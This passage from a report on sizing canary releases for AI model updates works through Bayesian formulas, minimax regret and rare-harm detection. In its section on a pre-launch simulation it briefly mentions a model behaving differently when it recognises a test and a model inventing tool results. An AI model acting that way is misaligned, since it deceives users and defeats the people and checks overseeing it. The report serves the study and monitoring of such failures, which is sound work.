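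| 50% | 248,000 | 7 hours | 1.0% |
| 10% | 110,000 | 16 hours | 2.2% |
| 1% | 33,500 | 2 days | 6.8% |

A team may have other reasons to run the canary longer, such as checking that weekend users respond the same way. But if average quality is the only question, a two-week canary at 1% delays the benefit for too many people, because 23% of the horizon has passed by the time it ends.

### When the team expects a gain or a loss

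A team often has some reason to expect an improvement, or to fear the opposite. Let σₙ = τ√(n/(n + k)) be the standard deviation of the posterior mean, as before. For any prior mean m, the expected gain over keeping the incumbent for everyone is

n × m + (N − n) × [m × Φ(m/σₙ) + σₙ × φ(m/σₙ)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The first term is what the canary itself gains or loses. The bracket is the average gain for each later conversation. A more general expression from Feit and Berman, in which both versions are uncertain, reduces to this one when the team knows the incumbent's performance exactly. There is no simple formula for the best n, but a computer can find it at once by trying different sizes.

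For a horizon of 100 million, with s and τ unchanged, the best sizes are as follows.

| Expected effect (percentage points) | Best canary |
|---|---|
| −2 | 53,500 |
| −1 | 165,000 |
| 0 | 352,000 |
| +1 | 600,000 |
| +2 | 887,000 |

The canary should be larger when the team is more optimistic. An approximation from Stallard and colleagues for large horizons helps explain why. In this report's notation it is

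n* ≈ √(N × s² × p₀/(2L)),

where p₀ is the prior density at an effect of exactly zero, and L is the average loss from putting a conversation in the canary instead of giving it the better version. When p₀ is high, the two versions are likely to be close, so more data could easily change the decision. Moving m one point up or down lowers p₀ by the same 39%. But moving it up cuts L by 79%, because most canary conversations now get what is probably the better version, while moving it down raises L to 2.7 times its former value.

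This is contrary to conventional planning. Stallard and colleagues point out that a significance test needs fewer patients when doctors expect a larger improvement, because a large difference is easier to detect.

The direction also depends on the kind of cost the test has. Chick and colleagues work through a model from Morris DeGroot's 1970 textbook on statistical decisions, in which each observation has a fixed price whether the new option is good or bad. In that model the best size is greatest at m = 0 and falls as m moves away from 0 in either direction, because a team with a strong expectation is unlikely to change its mind. The square root appears here too, since cutting the price per observation to an eighth in their example raises the best size from 207 to 594, close to a factor of √8. A canary whose main expense is human grading behaves more like this model, so optimism is no reason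 to make it larger.

When the team expects a loss, there may be no canary worth running, because a small one is unlikely to change the decision. If m is −1 point and the horizon is below about 102,000, no canary is worth running and the team should keep the incumbent. Just above that horizon, the best size jumps from zero to about 2,500.

### How precise the size needs to be

The best size depends on guesses about τ, m and the horizon, so the chosen size may be wrong. For 100 million conversations and m = 0, a wrong size lowers average quality only slightly.

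| Canary size | Share of attainable gain lost |
|---|---|
| 35,200 (a tenth of the best size) | 3.4% |
| 176,000 (half) | 0.88% |
| 352,000 (best) | 0.70% |
| 703,000 (double) | 0.88% |
| 3.5 million (ten times) | 3.6% |

The loss has two parts. The first is the share of the horizon that passes before the decision, n/N, and the second is the loss from wrong decisions, about k/(2n). At the best canary size the two are equal, at 0.35% each. Halving the canary from that size halves the first part and doubles the second, so the total loss rises by only a quarter.

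The best canary size is roughly proportional to 1/τ, so a team that believes effects are twice as variable as they really are will run a canary half as large as it should. The team then loses 0.18% of the attainable gain, or about 700 resolved requests out of 399,000. A team can safely round a canary size of 352,000 to 300,000 or 400,000.

Stallard and colleagues found a similarly flat optimum when they analysed a trial of a vaccine against Hib, a bacterial infection, in Navajo children. Stallard and colleagues assumed that the result would affect 108,000 children over 20 years. The best design had 3,162 children in the vaccine group and 1,585 in the placebo group. Their approximate formula gave 3,524 and 2,089, which is 11% and 32% too many, but the expected number of infections rose only from 416.9 to 417.4.

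Feit and Berman note that making a test too large loses less than making it too small by the same number of people. In the running example, a canary that is 200,000 conversations too small loses 0.96% of the attainable gain, and one that is 200,000 too large loses 0.78%. But half the best size and double the best size do equally well on average, and the smaller one is the better choice for a team worried that the new version could turn out much worse than anyone expected, because it exposes only a quarter as many people.

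Choosing the wrong canary size loses more of the attainable gain when the horizon is short. At a horizon of 10,000 conversations, the best canary loses 47% of that gain, one half as large loses 51%, and one twice as large loses 54%. A canary a tenth of the best size, or about 200 conversations, loses 73%.

### When both versions are uncertain

A company choosing between two new web pages has no well-known incumbent. Feit and Berman's "Test & Roll" model covers this case. The company shows each page to n visitors and then gives the better performer to the remaining N − 2n. Each page's average result has the same prior, with spread σ, and the best number of visitors per page is

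n* = √((N/4)(s/σ)² + ((3/4)(s/σ)²)²) − (3/4)(s/σ)².

The formula resembles the canary formula with N/4 in place of N/2, but σ is the spread for one page, whereas τ is the spread of the difference between two versions. If both pages vary independently, their difference has a spread of √2 × σ. A fair comparison of the two designs uses the running example's spread of 0.01 for this difference. For 100 million units, the formula then gives about 350,000 per version, so the whole test is twice as large as the canary, because both averages are now noisy and the company has to measure both.

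In Feit and Berman's example of a website with 100,000 expected visitors, click rates average 68%, with a spread of 3 percentage points between versions of a page. We can restate their results as shares of the attainable gain, which here is the extra clicks from knowing the better page in advance instead of picking one at random.

| Plan | Visitors tested | Expected clicks | Share of attainable gain |
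|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a page at random | 0 | 68,000 | 0% |
| Significance test | 36,936 | 69,060 | 63% |
| Test & Roll | 4,568 | 69,536 | 91% |
| Thompson sampling | all | 69,672 | 99% |
| Perfect information | 0 | 69,693 | 100% |

Feit and Berman report that Test & Roll has a regret of 0.22% of all clicks. Most of those clicks would have come with either page, so the regret is small partly because the pages are similar. The regret is 9% of what the company could gain by choosing well.

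Thompson sampling does better because it never commits to one page. Before each visit, the software draws a click rate for each page at random from the current posterior, shows the page with the higher draw, and updates the posterior with the result. A page that looks good early by luck loses its lead as more visitors arrive, whereas a company that picks the worse page after a Test & Roll keeps showing it. In Feit and Berman's simulations, Thompson sampling's advantage was largest when there were many versions to compare or when the differences between them were moderate. The advantage is smaller for small differences, which matter little, and for large ones, which both methods find.

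In this example, the extra flexibility adds 136 clicks. In a reply to readers of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Feit and Berman reported that many companies had tried Thompson sampling or similar methods and given up. The companies had to keep several versions running reliably, and customer-service staff couldn't tell which one a customer had seen. Thompson sampling also needs quick results. In their teaching material, Feit and Berman recommend Test & Roll when outcomes take a long time to measure, such as whether users renew their subscriptions.

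Most software releases fall between the two cases, because the team knows a lot about the incumbent but not everything. Feit and Berman call this an incumbent/challenger test and show that the new version should always receive the larger group. When both versions have the same expected performance, their formulas imply that the new version should get enough extra conversations to make up for the difference in prior knowledge. For example, if s is 0.5 and the spread is 0.001 for the incumbent and 0.01 for the new version, prior knowledge is equivalent to 250,000 test conversations for the incumbent and 2,500 for the new version. The best test therefore gives the new version 247,500 more conversations. For a horizon of 100 million, the groups are about 351,000 for the new version and 103,000 for the incumbent. Below a horizon of about 50 million, the incumbent needs no test group.

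In a live rollout, everyone outside the canary is using the incumbent, so the team can measure the incumbent without setting up a special group. The team should use all of that data if possible, because comparing the canary with an equally small group of incumbent users doubles the variance of the measured difference and raises the best canary size from 352,000 to 496,000.

The best group sizes can also differ because one option is expected to do better. Feit and Berman analysed a retailer's catalogue mailings, expecting average sales of about $30 per customer who received a catalogue and $19 per customer who didn't. For a list of 100,000 customers, the best test sent catalogues to 1,884 people and withheld them from 588. Sales to the first group were also noisier, which calls for a larger sample, but when they assumed equal noise, the groups were still 1,949 and 771. More customers should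 get the option that will probably earn more, just as a canary should be larger when the team is more optimistic.

### Are these tests smaller than conventional ones?

Feit and Berman describe their tests as substantially smaller than conventional ones, and this was true in all three applications. The gap was largest in online advertising, where sales per user had a standard deviation of about $104 and a spread of $4.40 between campaigns. For 1 million users, the best test had 11,391 in each group, while the conventional formula gave 4.8 million. But the conventional figure was so large mainly because they chose it to detect a difference of 19 cents, the gap between an advertisement that has no effect and one that exactly pays for itself. Such a small difference would matter little to the advertiser's profit.

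As the website example showed, the comparison depends on the horizon. In the running example, the incumbent's performance is already known, so the conventional formula needs only one group and loses its factor of two. To detect a change of one percentage point with 80% power, it requires

(1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d² = 7.84 × 0.25/0.0001 = 19,600 conversations.

The conventional test size of 19,600 is impossible with a horizon of 10,000. The best canary reaches that size when the horizon is about 366,000, and for longer horizons the conventional test is too small. At a horizon of 100 million, the best canary is 18 times as large as the conventional test. For the website, the two are the same size when the horizon is about 5.8 million visitors.

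Stallard and colleagues made the same comparison in medicine, for a trial of a new treatment against a standard one that works for 20% of patients. A conventional trial of 111 patients, designed to detect a success rate of 35%, would be the best size for a population of about 3,000. A conventional trial of 704 patients, designed to detect 25.6%, would be the best size for a little over 100,000. The two approaches can lead to very different decisions even with similar sample sizes. For a population of 5,000, the best size under their method was about 100 patients. A treatment exactly at break-even would then be recommended 39% of the time, far above the conventional limit, but recommending such a treatment does patients no harm.

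The release rule can matter more than the canary's size. Suppose a team with a horizon of 100 million runs the conventional canary of 19,600 conversations. It loses 5.8% of the attainable gain if it releases whichever version looks better, but 24% if it releases the new version only when the improvement is statistically significant, because that rule rejects many real improvements. With 352,000 conversations, requiring significance raises the loss only from 0.7% to 2.0%. A team that prefers to require significance, perhaps because switching is expensive, has a strong reason to run the larger test.

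A team can also keep the conventional formula and change the effect it aims to detect. With s at 0.5, the formula gives the best canary size if d is 3.0 percentage points for a horizon of 10,000, 0.76 for 1 million and 0.24 for 100 million. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe a similar approach at Amazon in *Effect Size Estimation for Duration Recommendation in Online Experiments*, because there are too many experiments for specialists to plan each one. They set a single default d for every experiment, choosing the value that would have produced the greatest total benefit across past experiments, counting the effect on customers during and after each test and subtracting a weekly cost for running it. One default will suit experiments with similar horizons, but the best d falls by about 44% each time the horizon grows tenfold, so a service with both small and very large launches would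 need more than one.

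## Estimating the prior from past releases, and sizing without one

The best canary size in the running example, 352,000 conversations, depends on the assumption that a typical release changes the success rate by about one percentage point. A team can check this assumption against the measured effects of its earlier releases. But those measurements include chance variation as well as real differences, and most teams have only a handful of them.

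### Separating real differences from sampling noise

Suppose a team tested many past releases with canaries of 5,000 conversations each. With s at 0.5, chance alone gives each measured effect a standard deviation of 0.5/√5,000, or 0.71 percentage points. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 1.22 points, their variance is about 1.5, and chance accounts for 0.5 of it. The remaining 1.0 is the variance of the real effects, so τ is 1 point.

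A team that skipped this subtraction would set τ at 1.22 points and run a canary of 287,000 conversations. The error is larger when the past canaries were smaller. If they had only 500 conversations each, the measured effects would have a standard deviation of 2.45 points, and the team would choose a canary of 144,000.

A hierarchical model does the same subtraction when the past tests differ in size, and gives more weight to the more precise tests. Feit and Berman fitted one to their 2,101 website tests, which ranged from 100 users to 17.4 million. Their model has three levels. Visitors' clicks vary around the click rate of the page version they see, the versions in a test vary around that test's average with spread σ, and the test averages vary around an overall mean μ with spread ω.

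| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean click rate (μ) | 67.6% | 66.7% to 68.5% |
| Spread between versions in one test (σ) | 3.0 points | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| Spread between tests (ω) | 19.9 points | 19.3 to 20.6 |

Click rates differ greatly between websites, but versions of the same page usually perform alike. Feit and Berman plan new tests with σ, the spread between versions of a page, and ignore ω, the spread between websites, because a company will be choosing between versions of one page. Combining the two spreads would have shrunk their best test for 100,000 visitors from 2,284 visitors per version to about 360. An AI developer could make this mistake by pooling success rates from a coding tool and a customer-service chatbot, which differ mainly because the tasks differ.

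### What a handful of releases can show

With 2,101 tests, the interval for σ extends only about 3% either side of the estimate. Suppose instead that a team has five past effects, measured almost exactly, and assumes their mean is zero. If the effects are normally distributed, the sum of their squares divided by τ² follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of five squared standard normal variables. The 95% interval for τ then runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate, a factor of about four. The best canary size is inversely proportional to τ, so its range also spans a factor of about four.

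| Past releases | 95% interval for τ, if the estimate is 1 point | Best canary for 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 to 2.45 | 562,000 to 144,000 |
| 10 | 0.70 to 1.75 | 502,000 to 201,000 |
| 20 | 0.77 to 1.44 | 459,000 to 244,000 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.24 | 420,000 to 283,000 |

At one release every 60 days, five releases take ten months and 20 take more than three years. By then, the earliest releases may be a poor guide to the next one.

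When the canary measures average quality, this uncertainty about τ has little effect because the expected gain barely changes near the best canary size. Even if τ is at one end of the five-release interval, a canary of 352,000 loses only about 0.13% more of the attainable gain than the best size would.

Feit and Berman's advertising example also uses five past experiments, from which they estimated a spread of $4.40 in sales per user, with a 95% interval from $2.63 to $7.17. They suggest that a cautious planner could use the lower limit, which raises the best test size from 11,391 users per group to 18,486.

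A bigger problem is that the $4.40 measures the spread between campaigns, which corresponds to ω in the website model, but the planner needs σ. The published data gave average sales only for users who had not seen the advertisement, so Feit and Berman assumed that sales with the advertisement would vary in the same way. If σ were as small relative to ω as it was for websites, the best test would have about 62,000 users per group.

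### Missing candidates and new model generations

Past effects give a fair estimate of the prior only if the records include the failures. Suppose real effects have a mean of zero and a spread of 1 point, but the team's records cover only the versions it released, all of which were real improvements. The recorded effects then have a mean of 0.8 points and a spread of 0.6. The team would therefore give the next candidate a 9% chance of being worse than the incumbent, when the true chance is 50%. It would also run a canary of about 1.1 million conversations, three times the best size, because exposing users to the candidate would seem almost harmless.

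Even the recorded successes look better than they are. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, point out that some of the winners among thousands of tested features were merely lucky. If a release gained 2 points in a 5,000-conversation canary, the best estimate of its real effect is 2 × 1.0/1.5, or 1.3 points. One method they describe avoids choosing a prior distribution. The analyst splits each past test at random into two halves and learns to predict the result in one half from the other. Luck in the first half does not recur in the second, so the prediction captures only the real effect.

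The simplest way to avoid missing failures is to record the measured effect and standard error of every candidate that enters a canary, including those the team withdraws. The team can leave out candidates that fail offline evaluation, because the prior should describe only the versions that reach a canary. If the team later makes its offline evaluation stricter or looser, the old effects no longer describe the new candidates.

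A new model generation raises a similar difficulty. Feit and Berman say their method depends on past campaigns covering the likely range of results for the planned one, and they dropped a sixth advertising experiment because its costs and sales were so different from the others'. A developer whose records consist of small updates should expect a wider spread of results from a newly trained model. If the spread doubles, the best canary size for average quality halves, to about 176,000 conversations. The developer must judge how much to widen the spread, because no developer has launched enough generations to estimate how much results vary between them.

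### Simulating a release before it reaches users

A prior estimated from the effects of past releases is the same for every candidate, but Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI presented in June 2026, produces a separate forecast for each one.

Williams and colleagues select user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the candidate write the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5 Thinking, another of the company's models, then grades each response against fixed descriptions of known kinds of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast. After the launch, the researchers grade real traffic the same way.

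They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The data came from ChatGPT users who let the company use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, the developer service and conversations with attached files. One strength of the method is its realism, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 99% of traditional evaluations.

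The main trial covered 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others involved deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers registered forecasts shortly before the launch, then replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. They had not yet looked at the outcomes, but the model was already in use, so the final forecasts were not made entirely in advance.

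OpenAI's usual alternative, Challenging Prompts, consists of prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Over three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts on 16. Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the results could not indicate a direction. Without those three, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts on 7. The simulation is probably the better guide, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

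The simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay where it was under the previous release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). Both methods had a median error of about 1.5-fold, but the largest error was 5-fold for the old rates and 21-fold for the simulation. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least 1.5-fold and for only 3 of the other 9. A team can't use this pattern to choose a method, because it doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. Taking the geometric mean of the two forecasts would have reduced the simulation's largest error to about 8-fold without improving its median error.

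The large errors were also in the dangerous direction. The simulation missed by more than a factor of two in five categories, and the real rate was higher than the forecast in all five. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the live service. Without those, they estimate the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they believe was the main cause, but only further launches can show whether the forecasts have improved.

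Old conversations can also be a poor guide to what users will ask of a new model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. For recent OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But for the six categories most relevant to agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, which is when a team would most need a forecast.

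### Turning forecast errors into a prior

To use a forecast as a prior, the team has to decide how far the true rate might be from it. The errors are multiplicative, so it is easiest to work with logarithms. If the log errors follow a normal distribution around zero, half of them are smaller than 0.674 standard deviations. For a median error of 1.5-fold,

0.674 × standard deviation = ln 1.5 = 0.405,

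so the standard deviation is 0.60.

The usual prior for the rate of a rare event is a gamma distribution, because it is easy to update with a count of new events. A gamma prior is equivalent to having already seen some number of events, a, in some number of responses, and its standard deviation is 1/√a times its mean. Log errors with a standard deviation of 0.60 give the rate a standard deviation of √(e^0.36 − 1), or 0.66, times its mean, so a is 1/0.66², or about 2.3 events.

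A forecast of 3 harmful responses per 100,000 therefore provides about as much information as seeing 2.3 harmful responses in 77,000 live ones, even if the team simulated several hundred thousand responses. More simulation would reduce only the sampling error, and the 1.5-fold figure comes mostly from differences between the simulation and real use. For a rare harm, the team can add the events it sees in the canary to these 2.3.

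This prior makes large errors far too unlikely. Under the normal distribution for log errors, a tenfold error in either direction would occur about once in 7,800 forecasts. OpenAI reports that its tail errors can be roughly ten times larger than the median, and one of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold too low. The gamma distribution is even less suitable, because under it the probability that the true rate is ten times the forecast is less than one in 100 million.

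One remedy is to mix two priors. Suppose the team gives 95% of the probability to the original gamma distribution and 5% to another with a mean ten times as high, because about one forecast in 20 has failed badly. The expected rate rises from 3 to 4.35 per 100,000. The 5% is based on a single failure, so a careful team would also try 2% and 10%.

### When a few releases have very large effects

Average quality can have fat tails too, if a few releases are much better or worse than the rest. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) considers a firm with many ideas and a limited number of users to test them on. If very large effects are rare enough, a small test is worth almost nothing because its result is too noisy to change the firm's decision, so the firm should run a few large tests. If very large effects are common enough, they account for most of the possible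 gain and small tests can detect them, so the firm should test more ideas with fewer users each. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) summarises the extreme cases, in which the firm should either divide its users equally among all the ideas or, if it has few users, test only one idea.

*A/B Testing* (2018), an early version of the work, uses the third moment of the distribution, the average cube of the effects' size, to choose between small and large tests. Small tests are better when it is infinite. Azevedo and colleagues examined about 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a typical test had 20 million users. The effects fitted a Student t-distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has fatter tails, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. Their 2019 overview estimates 1.31 degrees of freedom for Bing. Below two, the standard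 deviation is infinite, so there is no τ to put into the formula for n*.

The large-horizon approximation still works because it needs only the prior density at zero and the average loss from being in the canary. Suppose half of all releases change the success rate by less than 0.67 points, as they do under the normal prior with τ at 1 point, but the tails are as fat as Bing's. The effects are capped at 50 points in either direction, the most that an incumbent with a 50% success rate can gain or lose. The best canary for 100 million conversations is then about 260,000, a quarter smaller than before. The attainable gain is about twice as large, and much of it comes from effects that even a small canary would reveal. A canary of 35,000 conversations would lose about 2% of the attainable gain, compared with 3.4% under the normal prior.

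Azevedo and colleagues' advice to run many small tests applies less directly. Their model ignores what happens to users during a test, on the grounds that the results afterwards matter far more. A team with one candidate also has no other ideas to test on its users. A laboratory with several promising versions of a model could follow the advice by giving each a small canary.

Fat tails also change how a team should interpret its results. With a normal prior matched to the variance at Bing, the analyst would shrink every estimate from a typical test by about 60%. With the fat-tailed prior, Azevedo and colleagues shrink small estimates nearly to zero and barely change very large ones. If switching costs nothing, the firm should implement any idea whose estimate is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero (a p-value of 32%). If switching costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, the threshold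 rises to 2.39 standard errors, stricter than the conventional 1.96, because most modest gains are luck.

A short record is especially misleading here. If one release in 50 has a very large effect, there is a 90% chance that five past releases include none, leaving the team with no sign that such effects are possible.

### Sizing by the worst case

A team that doesn't trust any prior can use minimax regret, which means choosing the canary size whose largest possible regret is smallest. The economists Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov applied this criterion to trial design in 2016. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection* (2024) follows their approach and gives the example of a company that wants to choose good product designs and has no interest in precise estimates.

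Suppose the team releases the new version whenever it does better than the incumbent in the canary. Two kinds of version can then cause large regret:

- A version slightly better or worse than the incumbent can lead to the wrong decision. Very small differences matter little and large ones are easy to detect, so the worst case lies in between, at about 0.75 times the sampling error s/√n. The expected regret there is about 0.17 × N × s/√n.
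- A very bad version is certain to fail the canary, but every conversation in the canary suffers. If D is the largest loss per conversation that the team considers possible, the regret is nD.

A larger canary reduces the first regret and increases the second. The worst case is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

n = (0.17 × N × s/D)^(2/3).

For 100 million conversations and s at 0.5, the size depends heavily on D.

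| Largest possible loss (percentage points) | Minimax-regret canary |
|---|---|
| 2 | 565,000 |
| 5 | 307,000 |
| 10 | 193,000 |
| 50 | 66,000 |

The last row needs no judgement, since a 50% success rate can't fall by more than 50 points. But its canary is sized for a model that never resolves a request, which any offline evaluation would catch. To use a smaller D, the team has to judge which losses are plausible, which is part of the information a prior would have included. Bounds of 2 to 10 points give about the same range of sizes as a prior estimated from five past releases.

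Kawato and Sakaguchi find the same sensitivity in tests that split users equally between two versions. In their example with 500 people, the minimax-regret test has 100 participants if the difference between versions is at most 1 unit, 56 if it is at most 3, and 24 if it is at most 10. With no limit on the difference, the worst-case regret is infinite for every test size. If the difference is limited but the noise is not, every size has the same worst-case regret, so minimax regret can't be used to choose among them.

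There is more agreement about what to do with the results. *Getting the Most Out of A/B Tests Using the Asymptotic Minimax-Regret Criteria* recommends choosing the new option whenever its estimated effect is positive. A Bayesian team with a prior mean of zero and no switching costs would do the same.

### The one-third limit

Kawato and Sakaguchi's one-third ceiling for equal-split tests doesn't require a prior or assumed bounds. If m people take part in the test and the other N − m get the version that did better in it, any test with more than N/3 people has a higher expected regret than a test with N/3, whatever the true difference and noise. The proof treats average results as normally distributed and m as a continuous number.

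The case of a tiny difference shows where the one third comes from. The test is then only slightly better than a coin toss, and its advantage over one, a, grows with the square root of m. Moving one more person into the test costs that person a. It also raises the advantage for each of the N − m others by a/(2m). The gain and the cost are equal when

(N − m) × a/(2m) = a,

which means N − m = 2m, or m = N/3. With a larger difference, extra test data lose their value sooner, so the best test is smaller.

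The result rules out some natural designs, such as testing half the population or splitting it equally among version A, version B and the later rollout. Kawato and Sakaguchi simulated these designs with earnings data from a US job-training experiment. For a population of 20,000, regret was 28.2% of the largest possible amount when a third of the people were in the test, 31.9% with half and 36.1% with two thirds. The worse option was chosen 10.6% of the time after the two-thirds test, compared with 18.7% after the one-third test, but the larger test left too few people to benefit from the better choice.

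No size up to N/3 can be ruled out, because each is best for some combination of difference and noise. With a horizon of 100 million conversations, that limit is 33 million, whereas the best equal-split test under the running example's prior has about 700,000. A team can narrow the range by limiting the differences it considers plausible. If it assumes the two versions differ by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, only totals between about 140,000 and 5.6 million remain.

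The theorem covers a 50/50 experiment with two uncertain versions. It doesn't apply to a canary against a known incumbent, where everyone in the canary gets the new version. If that version is better, a larger canary always has lower regret, up to giving it to everyone at once, so no size is worse than another in every case. The one-third limit does apply if the team considers a gain and a loss of the same size equally likely, because the regret averaged over the two has the same form as in the 50/50 experiment.

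## Canary size when the question is a rare harm

Every conversation in a canary provides some evidence about average quality. But a rare harm affects very few conversations, so even a dangerous version can get through a small canary without an incident. The best canary size therefore depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

### A hidden defect

Suppose a retrained model may have a hidden defect that makes it give dangerous advice in response to certain unusual requests. A defective version causes a harmful event in a fraction λ of its conversations, and a sound version never causes one. The new version handles n conversations during the canary. If any of them leads to a harmful event, the team returns everyone to the incumbent when the canary ends. Otherwise, everyone gets the new version. Stopping the canary at the first harmful event would be better than waiting for it to end.

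A defective version gets through one conversation without harm with probability 1 − λ, and through n conversations with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn). This is the chance that the canary misses the defect, in which case the defective version also handles the other N − n conversations. The expected number of conversations it serves is

n + (N − n)e^(−λn).

A larger canary raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total is smallest when

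e^(λn) = 1 + λ(N − n).

Since n appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by repeated substitution. For a horizon of 100 million conversations and a λ of 1 in 100,000, λN is 1,000. Ignoring the n on the right gives λn = ln 1,001 = 6.91, so n is about 691,000. Substituting this value into the right-hand side gives λn = ln 994 = 6.90, or 690,000 conversations, and further rounds barely change it.

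| Rate of harm in a defective version | Best canary | Share of horizon | Chance of missing the defect | Harmful events with no canary | Harmful events with the best canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,000 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 690,000 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 4.6% | 1.0% | 100 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 10 million | 22 million | 22% | 11% | 10 | 3.1 |
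| 1 in 100 million | 44 million | 44% | 64% | 1 | 0.8 |

The last two columns give the expected number of events if the version is defective. At 1 in 100,000, the best canary prevents more than 99% of the harm. Of the remaining 7.9 events, 6.9 happen in the canary.

For the more common harms, the best canary size is close to ln(λN)/λ, so it grows slowly with the horizon. If the horizon is 1 billion conversations instead of 100 million, the best canary for a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations grows only from 690,000 to 921,000, while a canary sized for average quality would more than triple. This is because the chance of missing a defect falls exponentially as the canary grows, whereas the loss from misjudging average quality falls much more slowly.

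For the rarest harms, the best canary size approaches half of all conversations. The chance of catching the defect is then roughly proportional to n, and N − n conversations are left to protect, so the benefit is roughly proportional to n(N − n), which is largest at n = N/2. If the harm occurs in 1 in 100 million conversations, even the best canary size, 44 million conversations, reduces the expected harm by only a fifth.

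A canary sized to measure average quality is a poor check for rare harms. A canary of 352,000 conversations, the best size for measuring success rates, would miss 3% of defects that occur in 1 in 100,000 conversations, 70% of those that occur in 1 in 1 million, and 97% of those that occur in 1 in 10 million.

Choosing the wrong size also matters more than it did for average quality, especially if the canary is too small. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a canary half the best size leads to 35 expected events instead of 8, because it misses 3% of defects instead of 0.1%. A canary twice the best size leads to 14.

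In practice, the team doesn't know λ. If a defect is equally likely to have a rate of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million, a canary of about 2.3 million conversations minimizes the expected number of events. With a canary this size, a defective version is expected to cause 14 events instead of 370. The canary is more than three times as large as the best one for a rate of 1 in 100,000, so a team that is unsure about λ should choose a size well above what the most common harm requires.

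### Why the chance of a defect drops out

The best canary size doesn't depend on π, the probability that the version is defective. The expected harm is π times the harm expected from a defective version, since a sound version harms nobody and always passes. Raising π from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected harm by ten at every canary size, so the same size is still best. The best size doesn't depend on the cost of each harmful event either, for the same reason.

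The probability matters again once each tested conversation has a cost of its own, such as grading, because the team then also pays to test sound versions. Let c be that cost and ℓ the amount a defective version loses per conversation. The condition for the best size becomes

e^(λn) = [1 + λ(N − n)] / [1 + c/(πℓ)].

Taking logarithms shows that the new cost reduces the best size by about ln(1 + c/(πℓ))/λ.

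Suppose λ is 1 in 100,000 and each harmful event costs $12,000. A defective version then causes 12 cents of harm per conversation, or a net loss of 10 cents after subtracting the 2-cent benefit from the earlier example. Grading costs 1 cent per conversation.

| Chance of a defect | Best canary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 621,000 |
| 1% | 451,000 |
| 0.1% | 229,000 |
| 0.01% | none |

When the chance of a defect falls from 1% to 0.1%, the best canary size only halves. It reaches zero at 0.01%, where the first graded conversation has a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing a defect that would cost $10 million over the whole horizon. Grading that conversation therefore saves an expected 1 cent, which is exactly what it costs to grade.

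Delay has the same effect and usually costs more. For each conversation tested in a canary with 10% of traffic, nine others stay on the old version. If a sound new version is worth 2 cents more per conversation, the delay costs about 18 cents per conversation tested. With this cost replacing the grading cost, and a 1% chance of a defect, the best canary has about 171,000 conversations and misses 18% of defects. A team that wants to catch rare defects should therefore give the canary a large share of traffic, unless harm could build up quickly before anyone notices it.

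### When some harm is normal

The hidden-defect model assumes that a sound version never causes the harm, which is rarely true of chatbots. In the running example, the incumbent causes 3 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, so an equally safe new version would cause about 21 in a canary of 690,000. If the team withdrew a version after any harmful event, it would reject almost every release, so it has to judge whether the new version's rate is above the break-even rate.

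A milder harm might have a break-even rate of 15 per 100,000. A simulation of the release forecasts 10 per 100,000, and the team again gives that forecast as much weight as 2.3 observed events. The break-even rate is 1.5 times the forecast, a gap equal to the median forecasting error, so the two rates are close enough for a test to change the decision.

The forecast is equivalent to 2.3 events in 23,000 conversations, because 2.3/23,000 is 10 per 100,000. With a gamma prior, the team simply adds the new events and conversations to these totals. After k events in a canary of 50,000 conversations, the posterior mean is

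(2.3 + k)/(23,000 + 50,000).

The team deploys if this is below 15 per 100,000, which means

2.3 + k < 73,000 × 15/100,000 = 10.95.

So k must be less than 8.65, and the team deploys if it sees 8 or fewer events. With 8 events the posterior mean is 10.3/73,000, or 14.1 per 100,000, and with 9 it is 15.5 per 100,000.

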